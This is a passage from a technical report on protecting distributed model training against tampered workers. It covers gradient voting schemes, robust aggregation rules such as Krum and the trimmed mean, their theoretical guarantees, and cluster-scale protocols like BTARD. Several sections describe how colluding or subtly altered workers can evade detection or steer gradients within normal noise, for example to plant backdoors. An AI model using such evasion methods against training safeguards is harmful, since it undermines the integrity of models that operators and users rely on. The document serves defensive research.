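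It also makes voting possible without a central server. All the voting schemes here assume a trustworthy server that collects the gradients and counts the votes, but ring all-reduce has no such server. Workers given the same batch could instead compare short hashes of their gradients, and one member of each majority could add its gradient to the ring. The other workers in the majority hold the same gradient, so they can compute its gradient checksum themselves. If the contributor adds something else, the checksum totals will not match. This catches false gradients that the network adds correctly, which the gradient checksum alone would accept.

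### Keeping colluders apart

Groups of 2f + 1 workers require a lot of computation, so later schemes use about three copies, which means colluding workers may win some votes. DETOX, a 2019 successor to DRACO, keeps fixed groups and relies on the Byzantine workers being spread at random. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker who knows the assignment and chooses which workers to control. With 15 workers in five groups of three, such an attacker can falsify a fifth of the gradients by controlling two workers in the same group.

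ByzShield avoids this by giving each worker several small pieces of data and different partners for each piece. With 15 workers, it arranges 25 pieces in a five-by-five grid and divides the workers into three sets of five. Within each set, the workers split the whole grid, taking five pieces each. The pattern comes from Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Two workers in the same set share no pieces, and two in different sets share exactly one. Two colluders can therefore outvote the third worker on at most one of the 25 pieces.

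Aspis, which Konstantinidis and colleagues proposed in 2022, assigns one piece to every possible trio of workers. Fifteen workers form 455 trios, and each worker belongs to 91 of them. The table shows the largest share of gradients that an attacker can falsify when there are 15 workers and three copies of each piece.

| Altered workers | No repetition | Fixed groups (DETOX) | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
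| 2 | 13.3% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 40% | 32% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

Fixed groups do worse than no repetition when two altered workers are in the same group of three, because they outvote the third member and its correct work is lost. ByzShield has the same problem once six workers are altered. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that Aspis reduced the share of falsified gradients by 16% to 99% compared with earlier methods in their experiments with strong attacks. The advantage is greatest when few workers are altered.

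Aspis also tries to identify the altered workers. The server links two workers if they agree on every piece they share. Correct workers all agree with one another, so they form a fully linked set, and the server looks for the largest such set. How well this works depends on the attack:

- **Independent attackers** falsify every piece they receive. They disagree with all the correct workers, so Aspis identifies every one of them.
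- **Colluding attackers** know the assignment and the detection method, and the attacker can control different workers at each step. They can avoid identification by disagreeing with only some of the correct workers.
- **Randomly chosen attackers** stay the same for a number of steps and falsify a piece only when they hold the majority.

Suppose three of seven workers, numbered 1, 2 and 3, are altered and collude to escape detection. Their gradients disagree with those of workers 4, 5 and 6 but always agree with those of worker 7. The server then finds two sets of four workers that all agree with one another, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and cannot tell which is correct. It falls back on majority votes and takes the median of the winning gradients, which limits the damage but no longer gives the exact sum.

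Even then, the colluders can falsify only pieces whose three workers all come from the first six. Those six workers form 20 trios, and the colluders hold the majority in half of them, so they can falsify 10 of the 35 pieces. In general, f colluders can falsify at most half as many pieces as there are trios among 2f workers.

Konstantinidis and colleagues designed Aspis+ for attackers that control the same workers over many steps. It uses fewer pieces and shuffles the assignment at every step, which gives the altered workers new partners to contradict. A worker that has contradicted more than f others must be altered, because at least one of those others is correct. In the experiments, Aspis+ found all the altered workers within five steps. The assumption that the same workers stay altered suits tampered hardware better than the assumption that the attacker controls different workers at every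 step, because a chip with a trojan remains altered even when the trojan is inactive.

These schemes have only been tested at small scale. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with up to 25 workers, and simulated many of the runs on a single machine. Aspis took up to five times as long as other schemes. With 15 workers, each has to send 91 gradients per step instead of one, and the batch has to be divided into 455 pieces, which can require a batch so large that the model learns less well. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis for fairly compact models.

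### Partial repetition when full voting costs too much

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 give up exact recovery of the gradient to save computation. Each worker computes gradients for several pieces of data, which overlap with other workers' pieces, and sends one combined gradient. The server applies a robust rule to these combinations instead of voting. The overlap makes the correct messages more alike, so a false one is easier to distinguish.

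Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, calculate how much closer the messages become. If n workers each average d of n pieces, the expected squared distance between a correct message and the true average is at most

β²(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

where β² limits how much the gradients of individual pieces vary. With 100 workers, the limit falls from β² for one piece each to 0.04β² for twenty. The typical distance is then about a fifth of what it was. It reaches zero only when every worker computes all the pieces, so an attacker can still make small changes within the remaining variation.

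In their experiment with 20 Byzantine workers out of 100, DRACO needed 41 gradients per worker. Their method came close to DRACO's training loss with 20 gradients per worker, about half the computation. A second version reduces network traffic by compressing messages, which they report DRACO cannot do. This version outperformed the other compressed methods when they combined it with the stronger of two robust rules.

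Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, used a similar approach, in which every pair of workers shares about the same number of pieces. With 1,000 pieces and 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, 40 pieces per worker (four copies of each piece) gave nearly the same result as training without an attack. They put the minimum for exact recovery at 110 pieces per worker, or eleven copies of each piece. This is the f + 1 copies needed when the server can do some of the computation itself, compared with 21 for voting alone.

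The savings are large, but both papers tested only easy problems. The 2026 experiments fitted a linear model with 100 parameters, and the 2025 paper added a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In both papers, the Byzantine workers reversed the direction of their messages, which is a crude attack. Neither paper tested a backdoor or a language model, so an operator worried about targeted manipulation has little reason yet to prefer partial repetition to exact votes on a sample of batches.

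### Forming the groups

Suppose an operator randomly divides a cluster of 63 workers into 21 groups of three, and two of the workers are altered. The first altered worker shares its group with two of the other 62 workers, so the chance that the second altered worker is in the same group is 2/62, or about 3.2%. With six altered workers, the chance that at least two share a group rises to 42%.

These figures assume that the altered workers are scattered independently. If both altered workers are in the same rack, behind the same switch or from the same lot of chips, and the operator forms groups by location, the chance that they share a group can reach 100%. Operators have a reason to group this way, because neighbouring machines can exchange data faster.

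Li, Xiao and Skoglund list malicious firmware and backdoors inserted through the supply chain among the causes of Byzantine behaviour. But they assume that the Byzantine workers are picked independently at each step, and Chen and colleagues also picked theirs at random. Supply-chain tampering would affect the same devices throughout training, and those devices would probably share a supplier or delivery.

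Each group should consist of workers that have as little in common as possible, with no rack, switch, chip lot or supplier accounting for a majority of any group. Suppose 21 of the 63 workers come from one tampered lot. If workers are assigned at random to 21 groups of three, the tampered ones will be a majority in about 26% of groups, or about five groups on average. If the operator puts exactly one tampered worker in each group, they will not have a majority in any. With 22 tampered workers, at least one group must contain two or more, giving them a majority there.

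Within these limits, the operator should randomly draw new groups at every step and record every disagreement instead of simply discarding the minority gradient. Two altered workers might still be placed in the same group of three and outvote the third, but the third worker's different gradient would show that something was wrong. Recomputing the batch on a trustworthy machine would then show which gradients were false.

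No such warning appears if all three copies are false and identical, as they could be with a trojan in a shared chip design. The vote would then select a false gradient, however many copies the workers computed. As with replays, mixing chip designs could reveal the change, but training would then incur the slowdown that Rhyner and colleagues measured when making results from AMD and NVIDIA GPUs match, in addition to computing every gradient three times.

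## Replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule

Voting removes a false gradient completely, but it requires several workers to compute the same gradient. A robust aggregation rule avoids this repeated computation. Each worker computes one gradient from its own batch, as in ordinary training, and the software combines the gradients with a formula that limits how far f bad ones can move the result. The result is no longer the exact average, and a small false change can look like the ordinary variation between correct gradients from different batches.

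### One worker can set the average

If worker 3 in the four-worker example knows the other three gradients, it can make the average (5, 5, 5) by sending (21, 17, 14). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same is true of any weighted sum in which every worker has some weight. To make the output equal a chosen vector U, worker n sends

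gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

where gᵢ is worker i's gradient and λᵢ is its weight. A worker that doesn't know the other gradients cannot hit U exactly, but it can still push the average as far as it likes by sending large numbers.

Suppose that for one gradient entry, six correct workers compute 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1.0. If a seventh worker sends 10, the average rises to 2.29, but the median, or middle value, is still 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives 1.04.

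If the seventh worker sends 1.2 instead, the average is 1.03 and the trimmed mean is still 1.04, so trimming stops the crude change but not the mild one.

### How the rules work

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values for each gradient entry, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values for each entry as v(1) ≤ v(2) ≤ … ≤ v(n), drops f at each end, and returns

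[v(f+1) + … + v(n−f)] / (n − 2f)

Both tolerate any f below n/2, because each value they use then lies within the range of the correct workers' values.

The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point. It is the vector z with the smallest total distance to all the gradients:

‖z − g₁‖ + ‖z − g₂‖ + … + ‖z − gₙ‖

Minimising the squared distances instead would give the ordinary average. Without the squares, a distant gradient has much less influence on z. No formula gives z directly, so software approximates it by repeatedly taking weighted averages that give distant gradients less weight. This can be slow, as the DRACO experiments showed.

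Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one worker's gradient and discards the others. It gives each worker the score

s(i) = the sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients closest to gᵢ

and returns the gradient with the lowest score. With seven workers and f = 1, each score covers the four nearest neighbours. In the one-entry example, 1.0 scores 0.06 and 10 scores about 319, so Krum returns 1.0.

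Krum ignores distant gradients because colluding workers could otherwise exploit them. Suppose five correct workers compute 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two altered workers send 100 and 17.5. The average of all seven values is 17.5, and the value nearest the average always has the smallest total squared distance to the others. A rule that counted every distance would therefore select 17.5.

Multi-Krum discards less of the workers' computation than Krum because it averages several gradients instead of selecting one. In the original version, the software runs Krum, removes the selected gradient from the pool, and repeats until it has m gradients to average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, analyse a simpler version that computes the scores once and averages the m lowest-scoring gradients.

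In large models, rules based on distances between whole gradients can miss a large change to a single entry. Suppose a gradient has a billion entries, each varying independently between workers by a typical amount s. The squared distance between two correct gradients is about two billion s², and it varies by roughly 90,000 s² from pair to pair. Changing one entry by 100s adds only about 10,000 s², so Krum could easily select the altered gradient.

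Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, combines the gradients from n workers, of which at most f may be faulty, in two stages. It first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f gradients. Then, for each entry separately, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. The second stage removes a large change to a single entry, but the rule needs at least 4f + 3 workers.

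Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah, Gupta and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), prepares the gradients for another rule. It replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself:

yᵢ = (1/(n − f)) × (the sum of the n − f gradients closest to gᵢ)

The mixed gradients of correct workers lie much closer together than the original gradients. The software then applies a rule such as the trimmed mean to y₁, …, yₙ.

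The table compares the rules' limits and the computation they require, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the accuracy of the approximation to the geometric median.

| Rule | Condition on f | Largest f with 63 workers | Computing cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 31 | dn |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 31 | dn log n |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | 31 | dn + d/ε² |
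| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 30 | n²(d + log n) |
| Multi-Krum, scores computed once | f < n/2 | 31 | dn² |
| Bulyan with Krum | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 15 | dn² |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | f < n/2 | 31 | dn², plus the next rule |

The factor n² comes from comparing every pair of workers. With 63 workers there are 1,953 pairs, and each comparison runs through all d parameters.

The next table applies the rules to the one-entry example, with f = 1 and m = 6. The correct average is 1.00.

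| Rule | Seventh worker sends 10 | Seventh worker sends 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| Median (coordinate-wise or geometric) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 1.00 | 1.03–1.05, depending on how ties fall |

Krum and Multi-Krum do worse than plain averaging against the mild change. The false 1.2 equals a correct 1.2, which makes the upper values look more typical. Krum therefore selects 1.1, and Multi-Krum discards the correct 0.8 and keeps both values of 1.2. The median does well here partly because the correct values happen to be symmetrical.

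The median does worse than the average on the third parameter of the four-worker example. The correct values are 3, 1, −2 and 2, which have an average of 1 and a median of 1.5. When worker 3 sends 3 instead of −2, the average rises to 2.25 and the median to 2.5, so the median is further from the correct average.

### A common measure of robustness

Allouah and colleagues introduced a measure called (f, κ)-robustness that puts these rules on one scale. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n gradients and for every choice of n − f of them,

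‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κV

Here ḡ is the average of the chosen gradients and V is their variance, the average squared distance from ḡ. The inequality has to hold for every choice because nobody knows which n − f gradients are correct. The output's distance from the average of the correct gradients is therefore at most √κ times their spread, √V, so a smaller κ means a better rule.

In the one-entry example, V is 0.0167. When the seventh worker sends 1.2, Krum's squared error is 0.01, or 0.6V, and the trimmed mean's is about 0.1V. When it sends 10, the ordinary average's squared error is 99V. That error grows without limit as the false value grows, so no κ bounds it.

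Allouah and colleagues proved that κ can never be below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose f = 1 and six of seven workers send 0 while the other sends 1. If the six zeros are the correct gradients, V is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But the false gradient might instead be one of the zeros. The correct gradients are then five zeros and a 1, with an average of 1/6 and a variance of 5/36. The output of 0 has a squared error of 1/36, which is a fifth of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/5, the value of f/(n − 2f) here.

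This limit grows without bound as f approaches n/2. Robust aggregation therefore needs a majority of correct workers, for the same reason that voting needs a majority of correct copies.

Allouah and colleagues also worked out κ for the main rules, apart from constant factors. The table writes r for f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | κ, up to a constant factor | Value with 10 altered workers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
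| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.14 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 |
| Geometric median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.13 |

Only the trimmed mean's κ falls towards zero as the share of altered workers shrinks. Even with no altered workers, Krum returns a single gradient, which normally lies some distance from the average. The median of skewed values can lie almost one standard deviation from their average.

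Mixing fixes this when few workers are altered. Applying it before a rule with coefficient κ gives a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With one altered worker in 100, this lowers the best guarantee for Krum from about 5.9 to 0.56. With ten altered workers, the formula gives 6.7, slightly worse than the guarantee for Krum alone, although mixing may still help in practice. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) restate that when n exceeds 2f by a fixed proportion, the trimmed mean and the geometric median with mixing both come within a constant factor of the best possible κ.

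### What the 2026 analysis of Multi-Krum proved

Many engineers prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it has done better in experiments, but its theory developed more slowly. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for the repeated version under an older definition of robustness. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that the simpler version is (f, κ)-robust.

The "optimal notion of robustness" in the paper's subtitle refers to κ*, the smallest κ for which a given rule satisfies the inequality. It is a way to measure rules and does not mean that Multi-Krum is the best one. Earlier results gave values of κ that were large enough to satisfy the inequality, but did not show that smaller values would fail.

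For 100 workers with 10 altered, the formulas place κ* between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum and between 0.50 and 2.62 for Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 90. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, but its guaranteed upper limit is much lower. Multi-Krum's lower figure comes from a general result that κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f, which is four times the lower limit for any rule.

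The proof of that result uses a mild alteration much like the one above. Suppose f correct workers send −1, the other correct workers send 0, and the f altered workers send a value just below 1. The altered values are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps the altered values and discards the correct −1s.

The analysis also helps with choosing m, since the upper bound is lowest at m = n − f. When few workers are altered, averaging fewer than about 17% of the gradients gives no better guarantee than Krum. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact κ* of the trimmed mean and both medians, so an operator can't yet rank all the rules by this measure.

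### The error that remains after training

The inequality limits the error in one step. To find its effect on a whole run, researchers ask how close training gets to a point where the gradient is zero, which is where ordinary training would settle. If each worker computes its gradient from all its data, Allouah and colleagues show that the best point reached in T steps satisfies

‖∇L‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

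where ∇L is the correct workers' average gradient and C depends on the loss function and the starting point. G² measures how much the workers' data differ. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between the correct workers' full-data gradients and their average.

More training shrinks C/T but leaves 4κG² unchanged. A better rule can reduce that term only so far. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, quote a lower bound from earlier work by Allouah and others. For any training algorithm, there are loss functions on which the final error is at least

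‖∇L‖² ≥ (G²/4) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

The average squared distance may reach G² + B²‖∇L‖², where B sets how much the differences between workers can grow with the gradient. If 10 of 100 workers are altered and B = 0, ‖∇L‖² can remain as large as 0.03G² whatever aggregation rule the operator uses.

The same theorem tightens the limit on f by showing that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee if f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B is zero, one third when B² is 1, and one tenth when B² is 8, so a majority of correct workers is not enough when workers' data differ strongly.

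Ordinary training computes each gradient from a batch of the data, which adds random noise. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) shows that the remaining error then has one part proportional to κσ², where σ² is the variance of this noise, and another proportional to κG². The analysis also allows for B, which increases both parts. The paper proves matching lower bounds, so a more careful analysis could not remove either part. If each worker sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, the noise part disappears, but the κG² part, which is due to differences in data, remains.

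All these results concern the size of the gradient. Training can reach a point where the gradient is small but the model contains a backdoor, so convergence alone is weak evidence against targeted manipulation.

### Robust training as optimisation with inexact gradients

Researchers used to write a new convergence proof for almost every combination of training method and robust rule. Gaucher and colleagues found a shortcut. They treat the output of a robust rule as a correct gradient with a limited error:

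‖output − ∇L‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇L‖²

The first term is a fixed error, and the second grows with the gradient. Existing theorems on optimisation with inexact gradients of this kind apply directly, so the proofs do not depend on which workers are altered or what they send.

With this approach, ordinary gradient descent reaches the lowest possible final error, up to a constant factor. Gaucher and colleagues also designed an accelerated method that reaches the same final error in fewer steps, and so with fewer exchanges of gradients. If a problem's condition number is 100, meaning that the loss curves up to 100 times more steeply in some directions than in others, ordinary gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 100. The accelerated method needs a number proportional to 10, the square root of 100.

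The accelerated method is faster but tolerates less tampering. At this condition number, ignoring constants, ordinary descent tolerates about 1 in 100 altered workers in the worst case, while the accelerated method tolerates only about 1 in 1,000. The proofs also assume a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. The result is more useful for designing and comparing methods than for setting the parameters of a language-model run.

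Other new work extends robust rules to the optimizers that large runs use. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) combines robust rules with Muon, an optimizer that transforms a whole matrix of momentum values before each update.

### The variance condition and whether it holds

Krum's original guarantee has a stricter requirement. It holds only if the correct gradients vary little compared with the size of the true gradient g:

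η√d·σ < ‖g‖

In this formula σ is the typical noise in one entry, so √d·σ is the typical distance between a worker's gradient and the true one. The factor η depends on the number of workers:

η² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)]

For 18 workers with five altered, η is about 12, so a worker's noise must be less than about 8% of the gradient's size. With one altered worker, the limit is 16%. If the noise is below the limit, Krum's output points, on average, within a known angle of the true gradient, so each step tends to reduce the loss. Otherwise, altered workers can steer the result with changes that look like noise.

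Noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. If a worker's noise is as large as the gradient, the batch must be about 144 times larger to meet the 8% limit. The condition also gets harder to meet as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum but the noise may not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore guarantee only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small, not that it settles at the lowest point.

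In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) measured the ratio of noise to gradient size over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier. Multi-Krum's condition failed at every batch size they tried, up to 256. They also tested minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together. Its condition is looser and held at a batch size of 128 with one altered worker, but with five altered workers the condition failed even at 256.

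With eight of 20 workers altered, an attack that kept its changes within the normal spread cut the accuracy of a model trained with minimum-diameter averaging from 67% to about 40%. Minimum-diameter averaging also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of workers. There are already 15,504 ways to choose 15 workers out of 20.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) lists several such assumptions in earlier papers and describes them as often violated in practice. Its own proof needs only a finite limit on the noise, provided the workers send momentum. Similarly, the error permitted by the (f, κ) results rises with the noise, so a noisy run still gets a weak guarantee instead of abruptly losing it at a threshold.

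The four-worker example shows how weak this guarantee can be. If worker 3 is altered, the correct gradients of the other three have a variance of 9.6 and average (−0.33, 1, 2), a vector of length 2.3. The best possible κ for one altered worker in four is 1/2, which permits an error of √(9.6/2), or 2.2. That is almost as large as the average, so the rule could return a vector close to zero and still satisfy the guarantee.

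El Mhamdi and colleagues' measurements come from small models and are weak evidence about large language models, whose replicas process far more data per step. An operator can measure the ratio during a test run on trusted machines. The noise variance is approximately the sum of the squared distances between the workers' gradients and their average, divided by n − 1. Subtracting one nth of this variance from the squared length of the average gives an estimate of the true gradient's squared length. If the estimate is close to zero or negative, the workers' batches are too small for the guarantees to be of much use. Repeating the measurement later in training matters more than getting a precise first value, because the ratio changes as the model improves.

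### Setting f

The value of f is an assumption about the attacker and can't be calculated from a formula. For independent faults, an operator can start from the cluster's failure records and add a margin. For tampering, it makes more sense to count the workers that could be altered together, such as those with chips from one lot or those behind one switch. If 21 of 63 replicas contain accelerators from the same lot, protecting against tampering with that lot requires f = 21. No value of f is large enough if every accelerator has the same trojan.

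Higher values of f come with weaker guarantees, even for a perfect rule. The table gives the best possible figures for 63 workers.

| f | Lowest possible κ | Permitted error, as a multiple of the correct gradients' spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.2 |

An ordinary average of 63 correct gradients has a random error of about 0.13 times their spread. One altered worker can therefore add an error about as large as the sampling noise that training already tolerates. However, an attacker can push in the same direction throughout the run, while sampling noise changes direction at each step.

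Setting f too low can let a crude change through. Suppose two of the seven workers send 10 and the other five compute 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. A trimmed mean with f = 1 removes only one of the tens and returns 2.8. The median returns 1.0 and has no f to set, which helps when the operator has little idea how many workers might be altered.

Setting f too high makes the rule discard correct work even when nobody attacks. For normally distributed values, the median of many workers has a variance 57% higher than their average, which is equivalent to throwing away 36% of the data. Krum discards far more, since it uses the gradient of only one worker. Multi-Krum with m = n − f keeps most of the gradients.

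Heavy trimming can also prevent a model from learning about rare data. Suppose a parameter matters only for an uncommon word that appears in 20 of the 63 workers' batches. Those 20 workers compute a gradient of 3 for it and the others compute 0, so the average is 0.95. A trimmed mean with f = 2 gives 0.92, but with f = 20 it drops every nonzero value and gives 0, as does the median. If this happens at every step, the parameter never changes. The overall loss might barely show the problem, so an operator should compare performance on rare words, languages or tasks before adopting a rule with a high f.

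In El Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments without an attacker, the robust system lost about 5% in accuracy, and the loss was larger with the smaller batch size. Raising the declared number of altered machines did not change how accuracy progressed. The classifiers had only ten categories, so these experiments offer little evidence about rare data.

The number of workers may limit the choice too. A run with eight replicas can tolerate at most two faulty workers with Krum and one with Bulyan. Treating each accelerator as a separate worker would raise the number of workers, but the accelerators in a replica usually compute different parts of one gradient, so their results are not comparable.

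### Why shuffled data makes the problem easier

Researchers developed much of this theory for federated learning, where one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, so their correct gradients differ no matter how large the batches are. G is then well above zero, and the lower bound applies in full.

An operator training on a single cluster can shuffle all the data before dividing it among the workers. Every worker's gradient then has the same expected value, so G and B are zero. The permanent error from differences in data disappears, and the limit on f returns to n/2. Batch noise remains, but the operator can reduce it with larger batches or momentum.

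Allouah and colleagues' experiments show how much damage uneven data can do. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier on 17 workers, four of them altered, and gave the workers very different mixes of digits. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five kinds of attack. Without an attack, accuracy reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
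| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Krum's 10% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten digits. Mixing helped every rule, but even the best combination lost 19 percentage points. On a harder image task with more evenly distributed data and two altered workers, mixing almost matched attack-free training when the altered workers learned from false labels, but a stronger attack still slowed training.

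The benefit depends on the data actually being shuffled across replicas. If the data loader sends program code to some replicas and prose to others, G is no longer zero, and correct gradients from replicas with unusual data will look altered. Operators should check the mix that each replica receives, including after a restart or a change in the number of replicas.

For well-shuffled data and a small f, the trimmed mean is a reasonable first choice. Its κ is within a constant factor of the best possible, it doesn't compare every pair of workers, and it discards few gradients. Mixing is worth the extra computation mainly when the replicas' data differ. As with voting, the machine that applies the rule must be trustworthy.

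## Running robust aggregation in a large training cluster

A robust aggregation rule compares the workers' gradients with one another, so the machine that applies it needs each gradient separately. All-reduce saves traffic by adding the gradients together in transit. After the first hop in a ring, a worker receives only partial sums, and an aggregating switch returns only the total. A worker that receives a partial sum of 3 can't tell whether it came from 3 and 0 or from 8 and −5. An operator who wants to use a trimmed mean or Krum therefore has to replace the communication step as well as the averaging.

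### Traffic and memory for 70 billion parameters

Suppose 64 replicas train a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per entry, each gradient takes 140 GB. The table compares four ways of combining the gradients in one step.

| Method | Each replica sends | Each replica receives | Memory for separate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 276 GB | 276 GB | None |
| Every replica gathers every gradient | 8.8 TB | 8.8 TB | 9 TB on each replica |
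| One central server | 140 GB | 140 GB | 9 TB on the server |
| Each replica aggregates one slice | 276 GB | 276 GB | 140 GB on each replica |

The simplest way to run a robust rule is to send every replica's gradient to every other replica, but this takes 32 times the traffic of a ring all-reduce. If a replica's network cards together carry 800 GB per second, the exchange takes 11 seconds instead of a third of a second. A central server reduces the traffic at each replica, but the server has to receive 9 TB at every step and send out the same amount.

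Slicing avoids both problems. Each replica cuts its gradient into 64 slices of 2.2 GB and sends slice 1 to replica 1, slice 2 to replica 2, and so on. Replica 1 then holds 64 versions of slice 1, applies the robust rule to them and sends the result to all the others. Each replica sends 63 slices in each phase, as in a ring. Slicing takes more memory than a ring, because a ring adds numbers as they arrive, while a robust rule needs all 64 versions at once. Those versions take up 140 GB, or 1.1 GB per accelerator when spread over 128 accelerators. Aggregating a tenth of the gradient at a time would cut that to about 0.1 GB.

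Slicing can load the network much more heavily than a ring, even when the traffic per replica is the same. If half the replicas are in one building and half in another, a well-ordered ring crosses between the buildings only twice and carries 551 GB between them per step. With slicing, every replica exchanges data with all 32 replicas in the other building, which brings the total to 9 TB. Salpekar and colleagues chose a ring for Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs to avoid such congestion, because the machines in one of its zones can send 2.8 times as much data as the links to other zones can carry. Sliced aggregation is therefore more practical when all the replicas are close together.

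### Rules that work on slices

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean need no change, because they treat every entry separately. Krum compares whole gradients, so a replica cannot apply it to one slice alone. However, squared distances add up over slices:

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = ‖gᵢ[1] − gⱼ[1]‖² + … + ‖gᵢ[64] − gⱼ[64]‖²

where gᵢ[k] is slice k of replica i's gradient. Each aggregator computes the distances between all 2,016 pairs on its slice and publishes them, which takes 8 kilobytes. Every replica adds up the 64 lists, calculates the same Krum scores and finds the same winner. Each aggregator then sends out the winner's version of its slice. The distances take each replica about 32 multiplications per model parameter, roughly as many as training on ten tokens of text. Multi-Krum, Bulyan and nearest-neighbour mixing can use the same lists. But a tampered aggregator could exclude any correct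 replica by publishing a huge distance for it, so the distances need checking too.

A median can also be computed from sums alone. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) do this in *GISKARD* for participants who want to hide their updates from one another. For each entry, the participants count how many of their values lie at or below a trial value, then halve the search range. Take the seven workers from the previous section, with values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10. The median is the fourth value, so the search looks for the lowest trial value with a count of at least four. In a range from −8 to 8, the trial values 0, 4, 2 and 1 give counts of 0, 6, 6 and 4, so the median is above 0 and at most 1. Further halving brings the search as close to 1.0 as desired.

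A count is a sum, so a ring or an aggregating switch could compute it, and no replica would need the 140 GB of memory. Sixteen halvings with one-byte counts would take eight times the traffic of an ordinary all-reduce. Each worker must add only 0 or 1 to a count, but in a plain all-reduce a tampered worker could add 50. Touat and colleagues prevent this with cryptography in small committees. Their protocol works if fewer than a quarter of participants are Byzantine, and they tested it with up to one million participants. Nobody appears to have adapted it to a training cluster.

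### BTARD

With slicing, each part of the result depends on one replica, which may itself contain a tampered device. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed the BTARD protocol to catch both false gradients and false aggregation without relying on any trusted machine. One step works as follows:

1. Each worker computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. It cuts the gradient into n slices and publishes a hash of each.
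2. Each worker sends every slice to the worker responsible for aggregating it, which checks the slice against its hash. This exchange pattern is known as butterfly all-reduce.
3. Each aggregator combines the versions of its slice with a robust rule, publishes a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
4. The workers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control, and use it to derive a test vector.
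5. For each slice, every worker publishes one number computed from the test vector, its own version of the slice and the aggregated result. If the result is correct, these numbers add up to zero.
6. The random number also selects a few validators. Each validator recomputes another worker's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step, and compares it with the published hashes.

The robust rule is CenteredClip, which lets each gradient pull the result towards itself but limits the strength of the pull to τ. The result x satisfies

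Σ (gᵢ − x) × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

In the seven-worker example with τ = 0.5, the rule clips the deviation of the value 10 to 0.5, down from about 9. The result is 1.08, compared with an ordinary average of 2.29. If the seventh worker sends 1.2 instead, the rule clips nothing and returns the ordinary average, 1.03.

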